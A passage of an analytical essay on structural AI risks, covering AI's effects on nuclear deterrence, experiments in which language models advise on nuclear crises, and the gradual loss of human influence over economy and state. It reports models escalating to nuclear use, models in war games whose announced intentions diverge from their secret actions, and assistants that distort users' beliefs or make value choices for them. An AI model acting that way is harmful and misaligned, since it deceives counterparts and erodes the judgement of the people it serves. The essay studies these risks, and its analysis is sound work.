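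Something like this may already be happening. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to its worry about advanced American conventional weapons, which are likely to become more autonomous. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American concern about that build-up then helped make it harder to extend New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. The treaty expired in February 2026.

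Missile defence creates the same difficulty. In January 2025 President Trump announced the "Golden Dome", a large expansion of American air and missile defences. In the example above, A's defence would let through about 40 warheads if B attacked with all 200, so it would protect A poorly against a first strike. But if A attacked first and left B with a single warhead, the same defence would probably stop that warhead. B therefore has reason to see the defence as part of a plan to attack, whatever A says it is for.

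### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

States protect their nuclear weapons by moving them on trucks or hiding them at sea. In 2017, the American research institute RAND held workshops on how AI would affect this protection. According to Government Executive (2018), RAND expected AI to rapidly improve one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons, which could lead the second country to build more or even to strike first. RAND thought that even a modest improvement in combining data could have serious effects. A later RAND report treats "hiding versus finding" as one of four basic military competitions that AI could change, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

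Faster image analysis would help an attacker target mobile missile launchers, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher that can drive at 40 km an hour, analysts need an hour to find it in the picture, and a missile takes another 30 minutes to reach it. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 km of where it was photographed, an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If software finds it almost instantly, the distance falls to 20 km and the area to about 1,260 square kilometres, which is a ninth as large but still far too much for one warhead to cover. To do better, the attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and correct the missile's course in flight, which takes more satellites and different missiles as well as better software.

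Submarines are harder to find because water blocks light and most radio waves, so searchers depend mainly on sound. AI can help pick a faint engine noise out of the background, but only if the noise reaches a microphone. A submarine moving at a slow 5 knots can be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres of sea a day after its last detection. An attacker also has to locate every submarine at the same moment, because a single one it misses may carry dozens of warheads. If B has ten at sea and A can locate each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, A knows where all ten are only 35% of the time.

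These difficulties give sceptics a strong case. SIPRI, citing work by the political scientist Charles Glaser, expects the most important retaliatory forces of technologically advanced states to remain survivable in the near term. Edward Geist, who co-wrote RAND's 2018 report, later argued in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI will help states hide their forces as well as search for those of others, because it can produce convincing deceptions. A state might send out decoy launchers with realistic radio traffic. SIPRI notes that machine learning systems are particularly vulnerable to attacks that corrupt their results, so a program that finds real launchers in tests might mistake inflatable ones for real ones in a war.

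The sceptics' case is weaker for small arsenals. SIPRI thinks that forces like those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable, because an attacker would have fewer launchers to find and destroy. Even a state with a large arsenal can't be certain that its countermeasures work, because a rival that had learned to track its submarines would keep that secret. In the example, B's leaders act on what they believe A can do, and they may overestimate it.

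Conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to hit Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and an early-warning radar that detects missile attacks. Russia's revised nuclear doctrine of 2024 lists drone strikes among the aerial attacks that might justify a nuclear response. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so damage to part of a large arsenal need not lead to disaster. But early-warning systems often serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and a state that loses one may not know whether its enemy was trying to disable its conventional forces or its nuclear ones.

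Correcting an AI system would not remove this risk, since a more accurate system would make hidden weapons easier to find. If A alone gave up tracking B's weapons, most of the danger between them would disappear, much as one of the two petrol stations could have prevented the price rise by not adopting pricing software. But B would still be afraid unless it could confirm that A had stopped. The United States, Russia and China also each face two other large nuclear powers, so restraint by one would not reduce the danger between the other two.

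### Less time to decide

AI may also speed up a war so much that leaders have too little time to judge what is happening. The danger is greatest for states such as the United States and Russia that can launch within minutes of a warning. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI, so they would take longer to fire and have more time to discover a mistake. India and Pakistan have a different problem, because they are neighbours and a missile fired by one would reach the other very quickly.

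A short deadline is dangerous because most alarms are false. Suppose a warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day of a crisis is one in 10,000, an alarm is ten times as likely to be false as real. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to report what turned out to be a false alarm. SIPRI worries that people under time pressure will accept a computer's output without checking it, a tendency known as automation bias. It also worries that as systems become harder to understand, even a sceptical officer will have trouble challenging them.

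Faster analysis could also help by leaving a president more of the available time to think, but that depends on how much the other side speeds up. If AI saves state B five minutes of analysis but allows state A to attack ten minutes sooner, B's president has five minutes less than before. A state that refused to speed up would still lose time to its rival's software, so it might have the least time of all.

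The evidence for this mechanism is mainly past near misses and reasoning about procedures. Experiments have tested how language models behave under a deadline, but the results are weak evidence of what a frightened president would do.

### What language models advise in simulated crises

Governments may use language models to assess a crisis or suggest responses. AI's role in nuclear command still seems limited to support functions such as maintenance and monitoring, according to The News International's (2026) report on SIPRI's latest yearbook. But models could still influence a nuclear decision by shaping the intelligence reports and military options that reach a leader.

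The first experiments gave reason for concern. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional nations. Most of the models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

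Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, which averaged about 16 turns each. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side whose action had been changed.

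| How often each model went at least this far | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in the area of fighting, while a strategic strike would hit the enemy's homeland. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The most accommodating thing they did was stop escalating, in 7% of their choices. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of the accident rule, though it had already chosen extreme actions. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately.

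The numbers come from just 14 appearances per model, since each played 12 games against its rivals and one against itself, in which it took both sides. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which may have made concessions look pointless. A real leader can lose a territorial dispute and still be much better off than after a nuclear war.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) was a much larger test and covered single decisions instead. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the test varied which country had to decide. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini 3.1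 Pro recommended actual use most often, in 1.9% of answers, although it was also the model most likely to advise against any escalation.

These rates are for single answers, while Payne's much higher rates count games in which a model crossed a threshold at least once, so the two aren't directly comparable. If a model had a 10% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so at least once in 79% of games lasting 15 turns. A low rate in single answers may therefore understate the risk if officials consult a model repeatedly during a crisis.

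Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was unstable. All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, so an official who wanted support for a threat could ask again until the model recommended one. Three of the eight models recommended nuclear options more often when the prompt also mentioned a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. Seven recommended them most often when advising North Korea. This need not be a mistake, because a weaker state might have more reason to make threats, and the scenarios have no correct answers to grade a model against.

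Developers have since replaced most of these models with more capable ones, and they could train future models to give more cautious advice. This makes escalatory advice a less clearly structural risk than the exposure of hidden weapons, because correcting one system might prevent the harm. But governments may not want a cautious adviser. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four games against the other models, which learned that they could safely push it further. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. If restraint loses in simulations like these, rival defence ministries that choose software by which system wins will both end up with aggressive advisers.

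### What leaders have promised

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). The two countries had never made this statement together before. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called the statement a good place to start and said it did not come from fear that either country was about to hand control to AI.

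By Jensen and colleagues' count, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, described a growing international consensus on this principle in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). But governments have not formally committed to renouncing AI launch decisions, according to Perry World House, and SIPRI finds no consensus on what human control means in practice. Giving an officer 30 seconds to approve a computer's recommendation might meet one government's definition but not another's.

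In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither the channel nor the dialogue includes enforcement or verification. She considers them confidence-building measures rather than arms control, meaning voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

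Two months later, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons specifically, and neither side has explained how it will work, as Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A binding treaty seems a long way off. Trump rejected global regulation of AI during the same trip, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

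A promise of human control is worth having because it would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself. But in the 200-warhead example, humans were already making every decision. A's or B's leaders attacked because of how many warheads they thought would survive, and the promise would not change that estimate. It also would not prevent a human from following a model's bad advice.

### Protecting the weapons as well as the decision

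B can reduce its exposure without A's agreement, which makes the nuclear case unusual, because a renter or a rejected job applicant can do very little alone. B could build more warheads or make its existing 200 harder to find. To have 20 left after an attack that destroys 99.5% of them, it would need 4,000, roughly as many as the whole American military stockpile. If it could hide its 200 well enough that an attack destroyed only 90%, it would have the same 20 left. Quieter submarines and better decoys would also alarm A much less than 3,800 new warheads.

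States could also agree to limit their means of finding or stopping each other's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted their missile defences so that each could still retaliate against the other. The United States left the treaty in 2002. A modern version might bar navies from following missile submarines in certain waters, or forbid attacks on early-warning satellites. But a state that gives up tracking also gives up its best chance of limiting the damage if war comes anyway, and few governments would do that in return for a promise they couldn't check.

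Warning arrangements are less demanding. If a malfunction makes one side's forces do something alarming, a direct line lets its leaders tell the other side. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) describes a case where such a line would help, in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and the other government has minutes to decide whether the interference was deliberate. But the rival still has to believe the explanation. In Payne's games, the models' announced intentions matched their actions only about 70% of the time, so an opponent had good reason to doubt a claim that the latest escalation was an accident.

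SIPRI suggests requiring several people to authorise any use of nuclear weapons, and training officers to check AI recommendations against other sources. A state can do both on its own. Storing warheads away from their launchers would give leaders even more time, but it could worsen the first problem by making the weapons easier to destroy if an enemy learns where they are.

### Why software is hard to inspect

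Under New START, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases and count missiles and warheads. Inspectors could not count software in the same way, because a military can copy a program in minutes and change it after they leave. The same image-recognition program might look for lorries, fishing boats or missile launchers, depending on the data it receives, so inspecting its code would not establish how its owner uses it. A state that opened its tracking system to inspection would also show its rival which hiding places work. The rival could then move its weapons there, which would be good for stability but is what the system's owner wants to avoid.

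Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches are hard to verify. Inspectors could confirm that a launch needs two officers to turn their keys, but they couldn't tell whether those officers would question a computer's warning in a real crisis. Compliance with the limits that AI companies have proposed for one another is similarly hard to measure, but companies can let outside evaluators work in their offices. A government is unlikely to let a rival's experts into its nuclear command centre for months.

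Perry World House thinks people often overstate the obstacles to agreements on military AI. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement would not become obsolete within months even if the models did. Much military AI also comes from private companies whose testing methods and standards are partly public, so negotiators could refer to those without revealing secrets. These facts make an agreement easier to write, but they help less with checking whether a state is complying.

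Governments could verify limits on physical things, such as the number of missile interceptors or the presence of warships in waters reserved for submarines, more easily than limits on software. Such limits would remain useful however often either side updated its software. Past limits came from treaties between two superpowers, and Perry World House doubts that this model can be adapted to three.

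## Gradual loss of human influence over economy and state

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It could take decades and happen without anyone deciding that it should. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who introduced the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that the loss could become permanent even if AI never improves in a sudden jump and never visibly disobeys. The later steps of their argument have less evidence behind them. It is much easier to show that most people could lose influence than that everyone could, including the people who own AI companies and run governments.

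### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because they need people to run. A company needs workers and customers, so it has to pay wages and sell things people want. A government needs taxpayers, voters, officials and soldiers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. The coup attempt by hard-line Soviet officials in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

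AI can replace much of this participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will eventually do most paid work better and more cheaply than people, and produce much of what people read and watch. It could also draft laws, run public services and do much of the work of police and armies.

Competition then rewards replacing people. A firm that keeps its staff while rivals switch to cheaper AI will lose customers, and a country that does the same may fall behind its neighbours, much as an AI developer that slows down alone falls behind other developers. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that can employ people, machines or both, describes two ways machines could replace people. Firms may reduce their human share gradually, or, if every firm is either all human or all machine, the human firms may disappear all at once when machine production becomes cheaper.

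In an invented example of the sudden case, human firms make a product for $100 and AI firms make it for $120, with AI costs falling by 10% a year. The human firms still have every customer after one year, when the AI firms' cost is $108, but have lost them all after two years, when it is about $97. A change that looks gradual across the whole economy could therefore give the workers in any one industry little warning.

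Finally, when people lose influence in one sphere, they are less able to correct problems in the others. People without wages have less money to support a political campaign and can't threaten to strike. A government that doesn't need their work has less reason to protect their income. If AI also produces most news and entertainment, it may persuade them that these losses don't matter.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

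Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%. AI doubles its national income from $1,000 billion to $2,000 billion but halves its wages.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| Income from capital | $400 billion | $1,700 billion |
| Tax on wages | $180 billion | $90 billion |
| Tax on capital | $120 billion | $510 billion |
| Revenue lost if wages fall by 10% | 6% | 1.5% |
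| Revenue lost if capital income falls by 10% | 4% | 8.5% |

The government now has twice as much money, so it could easily make everybody better off. But its incentives have changed. Before AI, a policy that cut wages by a tenth hurt the budget more than one that cut capital income by a tenth. Now the capital income cut would lose almost six times as much revenue as the wage cut. The taxes nurses and engineers later paid used to cover part of the cost of training them, and a general strike used to stop both production and revenue. Both effects are now weaker.

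Citizens can still vote the government out, perhaps for a party that promises to tax capital income at 40% and share the money. If a quarter of that income then moves abroad, the new tax raises $510 billion, the same as the old one, and if more leaves, it raises less. Owners of AI capital can threaten to withdraw it, which workers can no longer effectively do with their labor. If AI has also replaced most officials and police, a government that wanted to ignore an election would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

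This is a structural risk by the counterfactual test, because if one firm kept its human staff, nearly all of the harm would remain and the firm might soon go bankrupt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* also describes gradual loss of control as having no single agent behind it and no single defining event. Its cause is slow, as Shah and colleagues require of a structural risk. But a large country could do a good deal for its own citizens, since capital is less likely to leave a big market than a small one.

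### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on income that few of their citizens help produce, usually from oil or gas. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. Rulers with oil money can buy support and pay for a loyal police force, and their citizens have little they can withhold to put pressure on them. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, found that states that depended more on oil tended to be less democratic.

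Oil may not be the reason many oil-rich countries are authoritarian. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over much longer periods than earlier studies had and found that growing reliance on resources did not generally make a country less democratic. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. Countries with strong institutions may therefore keep them when AI revenue arrives, and most of the leading AI countries are democracies, though China is a large exception.

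Other differences between oil and AI make AI look worse. A company can build its next data centre in another country, which it couldn't do with an oil field. Oil states also still need human soldiers, whom AI might replace. But people still run rentier states, however badly those states treat their citizens. The comparison therefore supports a warning that a few people could gain power much better than a warning that humans could lose it altogether.

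### The American figures of late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production. The year is on track to be the first below 50% since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). A separate official measure, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reports that this measure had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century.

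Workers' share of America's income was already falling long before companies used generative AI, so AI can't explain most of the decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the recent productivity gains behind the decline to a decade of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and capital spending, according to Roytburg's *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (2026). He thinks AI has so far mainly concentrated the gains in fewer firms. In the 1990s, productivity gains from cheaper software spread quickly through the economy and wages then rose, but Roytburg warns that AI may not follow the same timetable.

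Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10% more AI raises wages but lowers workers' share of income from 53% to about 52.5%, because total output grows faster than pay. Actual pay has been weaker, with Daco describing real compensation in the second quarter as flat or slightly down. The disempowerment argument could hold even in a country where wages were rising, because a government weighing whose taxes it depends on would look at shares of income.

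The evidence on jobs is more recent and more closely related to AI. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005 to 2019 trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the missing workers were never hired, so they don't appear as layoffs.

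AI is only one possible cause of the gap. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. The gap is about 4.5% of the 33.4 million jobs expected, so the estimate is sensitive to the assumed trend. If white-collar employment had been expected to grow 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than it did before the pandemic, there would be no gap.

Figures on young workers are somewhat more consistent with AI causing job losses. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements that were entry-level was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021 to 2026, but it hardly changed across the whole economy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because more of them took jobs in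 lower-paying sectors. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, still sees "relatively little displacement" overall, and IANS's *US* (2026) quotes him as saying AI has increased demand for some work and created new occupations.

These figures are consistent with either the early stages of gradual disempowerment or a temporary slump in the graduate job market. None of them measures influence. A graduate who can't find an office job loses income and bargaining power but keeps the same vote.

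### How much people leave to AI

AI is now commonly used at work, but that doesn't mean it makes the decisions. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of American firms used AI, and about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to figures collected in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026). These figures are a year old and don't distinguish between a worker who has AI tidy an email and one who lets it choose suppliers.

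In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for something closer to a loss of control. They looked for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs, make value judgements for the user, or lead the user to act against their own values, for example by writing a whole message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common on personal subjects such as relationships and became more common over time. Users also tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly.

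One in a thousand is a low rate, but across a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day it would allow up to 100,000 severe cases. Sharma and colleagues don't count all advice-following as a loss, since a person who takes a good doctor's advice may be acting exactly as they wish. They connect their study to the wider argument by arguing that people will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI. If these teams of people and AI win because they are efficient, but their output reflects the human members' values less and less, more of society's important work will drift away from what people want.

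A safety check on single answers can miss a gradual loss of human influence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a system that can only give advice gains power at the rate its user stops questioning it. Suppose an official checks 90% of an AI's recommendations in the first month, finds them nearly always sound, and then checks a tenth fewer each month than the month before. A year later, the official checks about a quarter. If one recommendation in 100 is bad throughout, the share that are both bad and unchecked rises from 1 in 1,000 to more than 7 in 1,000, although the AI hasn't changed.

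### Whether owners and leaders would lose control too

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing accounts of how humans gradually lose power either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

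Davidson's economic objection is that people can own things even if nobody will pay them to work. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson replied that this is already true today. A third commenter pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. People who live only on capital need the state's protection more than workers do, and have less to offer the state in return.

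Davidson also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control. They could ask a truthful AI where events were heading, and they could cooperate because they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. Kulveit thinks Davidson misunderstands large organisations. In Kulveit's view, a government's AI would serve the institution rather than its leader, who might just approve whatever the AI proposed. Similarly, Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though he has almost no say in how the state spends them.

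Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and a later revolt drove out James II, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The example shows that monarchs can keep their title after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they can lose power without a fight.

One of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might accept the loss knowingly. A ruler could agree to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and let an AI take over afterwards. Each such deal would put pressure on other rulers to make one too, because those who refused might lose power before they benefited from waiting. Cooperation could also fail because the leaders couldn't agree on how to divide the gains. This is possible, but nobody has shown that the pressure would be strong enough to make people give up so much.

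Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit's argument applies even if AI is obedient. If every company's AI is aligned in the sense that it does exactly what the company wants, it will help the company replace its workers, and no AI will protect the workers. Davidson adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. He may be right, but if people gave up all their influence and later found that the AI was less well aligned than they had thought, they could not regain that influence.

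### Whether people could notice and turn back

A slow process gives people time to respond, and Davidson expects them to understand the problem much better once it has begun. Reuters reports that a voter backlash against the rapid expansion of AI already helped decide the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If angry voters slowed data centre construction, the process would partly limit itself.

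Davidson also asks why the economy, culture and state would make each other serve people worse, when they start out serving people fairly well and could just as well help each other continue. Kulveit and colleagues would have to answer that the falling need for human work is enough to overcome this mutual support. Whether it is depends on timing. In the invented country, citizens could pass a new tax much more easily while wages still supplied 60% of revenue than after the share had dropped to 15%, but at 60% few would see the need.

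Davidson tried to write the most convincing account he could of how humans might gradually lose influence, and he focused on what people would want to hear. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop offering models that warn of unwelcome facts, and new ideologies emerge in which people should step aside for AI. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, though still unlikely. Sharma and colleagues found that users preferred riskier conversations, which gives the scenario a little support.

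His complaint that the argument is too general is harder to answer. Even a rising labour share wouldn't refute the theory, since its supporters could say that the decline had not yet started. He asks them to name specific activities that would harm people and to estimate how strongly competition would favour those activities. A testable version might predict that governments whose revenue shifts from wages to AI capital will later spend less on schools and respond less to public opinion than similar governments without that shift. Researchers could check this against tax records and opinion polls, but only after the shift had happened in several countries.

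### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to learn how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them, and to find the points beyond which people can no longer recover their influence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that researchers still lack a formal framework defining gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

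National statistics offices could begin by measuring what they know how to count, such as the share of public revenue that comes from wages, or how often officials change what an AI has drafted. This would cost much less than the other remedies, but ministries and companies would have to keep and hand over records of their use of AI, which some would resist.

A single score for human influence would be hard to interpret. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence, but notes that any such assessment depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose. A country could score 0.5 because everyone had half their former influence or because half the population had none. Officials might also keep their formal authority long after they had stopped using it, so the assessment would need records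 of what they actually changed. No country publishes such a measure, and publishing one would not oblige anybody to act on it.

### Sharing the ownership of AI

If income moves from wages to capital, governments could give everyone some capital. Davidson suggests taxing AI, giving the money to all citizens, and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns. Since each person would own an account, their income would not depend on a yearly vote.

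The legislature would have to pass such a scheme, and present owners of AI capital would pay for most of it. To provide $20,000 a year at a return of 4%, each account would need $500,000. For roughly 270 million American adults, that comes to $135 trillion, about four times the country's yearly output. A government could build up the accounts over decades, but it would have to start before most people needed the money. This would be easier if AI made the economy grow much faster. The government would also have to deal with capital moving abroad unless other countries taxed AI too. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on large companies' profits, so this sort of coordination is possible, though that rate is half the invented country's.

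Alaska offers a small precedent. Since 1982 it has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for that year's payment, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Individual accounts would be harder to cut than a dividend, but a legislature that created them could also tax them. No country has tried anything like this on the scale needed to replace wages.

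Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather use the gains from AI to pay for work in caregiving, education and public services. He argues that full employment, unlike cash payments, lets workers demand better conditions. The government would have to pay these wages every year, and people would have somewhat more leverage than with a dividend, because a strike by carers does immediate harm. But if the government funds the jobs mainly to keep people employed, it can stop paying when it no longer needs their support.

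### Reserving public decisions for people

Legislatures could forbid governments to delegate certain decisions to AI, such as passing laws, jailing people or ordering police to use force. They would probably have to put the most important limits in constitutions, since a government could repeal an ordinary law to escape them.

The public would get slower and more expensive services. A rule that only requires a human signature would cost little but achieve very little. An official who has to approve 200 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will mostly accept what the AI recommends. It would be more useful to require people in the posts where a refusal matters most, as it did when Soviet troops refused orders in 1991. A few thousand human police commanders would cost far less than human review of every benefit claim.

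Countries that limited how much state work they delegate to AI might worry about rivals that didn't, especially in their armed forces. The limits would also apply only to the state, so a government that legally makes its own decisions may still have little choice if it depends on a few AI companies for most of its revenue. Existing rules on human review cover only particular kinds of decision, and no state has yet tried a general limit.

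### A personal AI for every citizen

Davidson thinks many oversight problems would be easier to solve if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. It could read a 900-page bill overnight, tell its user which clauses would affect them and help them find others who objected. Developers could sell these AIs, or governments could subsidize them for people who couldn't afford a good one. Users would have to share a great deal of private information. Nobody has yet provided such AIs to a whole population.

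Commercial developers may not build good AI advisers for citizens, because people like advisers that agree with them. A government that supplied the advisers would have an interest in what they told citizens about it. If most people used the same model, one error in its reading of a bill could mislead millions of voters in the same way, much as a hiring model used by many employers can reject the same applicant at all of them. Public money could support several independent providers, though models from different companies often make similar mistakes. Schools could also teach people to question AI advice. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes such lessons but acknowledges that they deal less with emotional attachment to AI than with mistakes in using it.

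Even a perfectly loyal representative needs something to bargain with. A union's negotiator is effective because the members can strike. In the invented country, a citizen's AI could explain how the government was neglecting them and what to ask for, but citizens' taxes would supply little of the government's revenue and their work would produce little of the country's output. Their main leverage would be their votes, so AI representation would work best if people adopted it while elections still decided who governed.

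## Whether one remedy could serve all seven cases

None of the obvious candidates for a single remedy helps in all seven cases, and each would make at least one case worse. A single remedy would save a great deal of work, because many remedies for structural risks need an institution that does not yet exist, and most are specialised. A loyal AI representative for every citizen, for example, might slow the loss of human influence over governments, but it would not stop share prices from collapsing within half an hour. A few shared methods that regulators adapt to each case look more promising than a single remedy.

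### The seven cases compared

| Case | What each actor gains | Why changing one actor fails | Speed of the harm | Can anyone measure it? | Who could act | Remedy with the best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing agents | Higher profits | A seller who goes back to the competitive price earns less over time | Weeks or months | Partly, because the competitive price is an estimate | Competition authorities, online marketplaces | More sellers and less similar agents, in experiments |
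| Trading programs | A sale before the price falls further | The other funds still sell | Seconds or minutes | Yes, from prices | Exchanges, market regulators | Trading halts, in real markets |
| Hiring models | Better screening for less money | The other employers still reject the same people | Months or years | Only by following applicants across employers | Regulators, software vendors | Varied models, in simulations |
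| Teams of AI agents | More of their own users' work done | The other agents copy the cheat or use up the budget | Minutes or hours | Inside one company, but rarely between companies | Companies that use agents, platforms | A safety lead with a written specification, in experiments |
| AI developers | A lead over rivals | The rivals carry on | Months or years | Partly, because every proposed measure has gaps | Governments, or the leading developers together | None yet for a joint limit |
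| Nuclear-armed states | Less damage if war comes | Rivals can't confirm the change | Years to build up, minutes in a crisis | Weapons yes, software no | The governments themselves | Treaties that limit physical weapons |
| Loss of human influence | Cheaper work and services | Competitors still replace people | Decades | No agreed measure exists | Legislatures | None on the necessary scale |

In all seven cases, an actor that changes alone bears the burden, while other people get most of the benefit. Several of these harms are also invisible from inside a single fund or employer.

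The cases differ most in who gets hurt. Two employers that buy the same screening software can both end up with worse staff, and five AI teams racing each other each have a lower expected payoff than if all had kept to full safety. These actors would gain from a rule that bound all of them, so they have a reason to ask for one, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Two sellers who keep their prices high both gain at their customers' expense, so they would oppose any rule that worked. The loss of human influence falls between these cases, because the people who own AI capital gain first and would lose control only later, if at all.

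Speed matters partly because it determines how much regulators can learn. Sharp falls in share prices are over in minutes and happen every few years. American regulators tightened their rules after 2010 and saw the new trading halts work in 2020, and China learned within four trading days that its version was a mistake. Nobody will get that many chances to correct a remedy for a harm that takes decades, or for nuclear war.

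### Where remedies conflict

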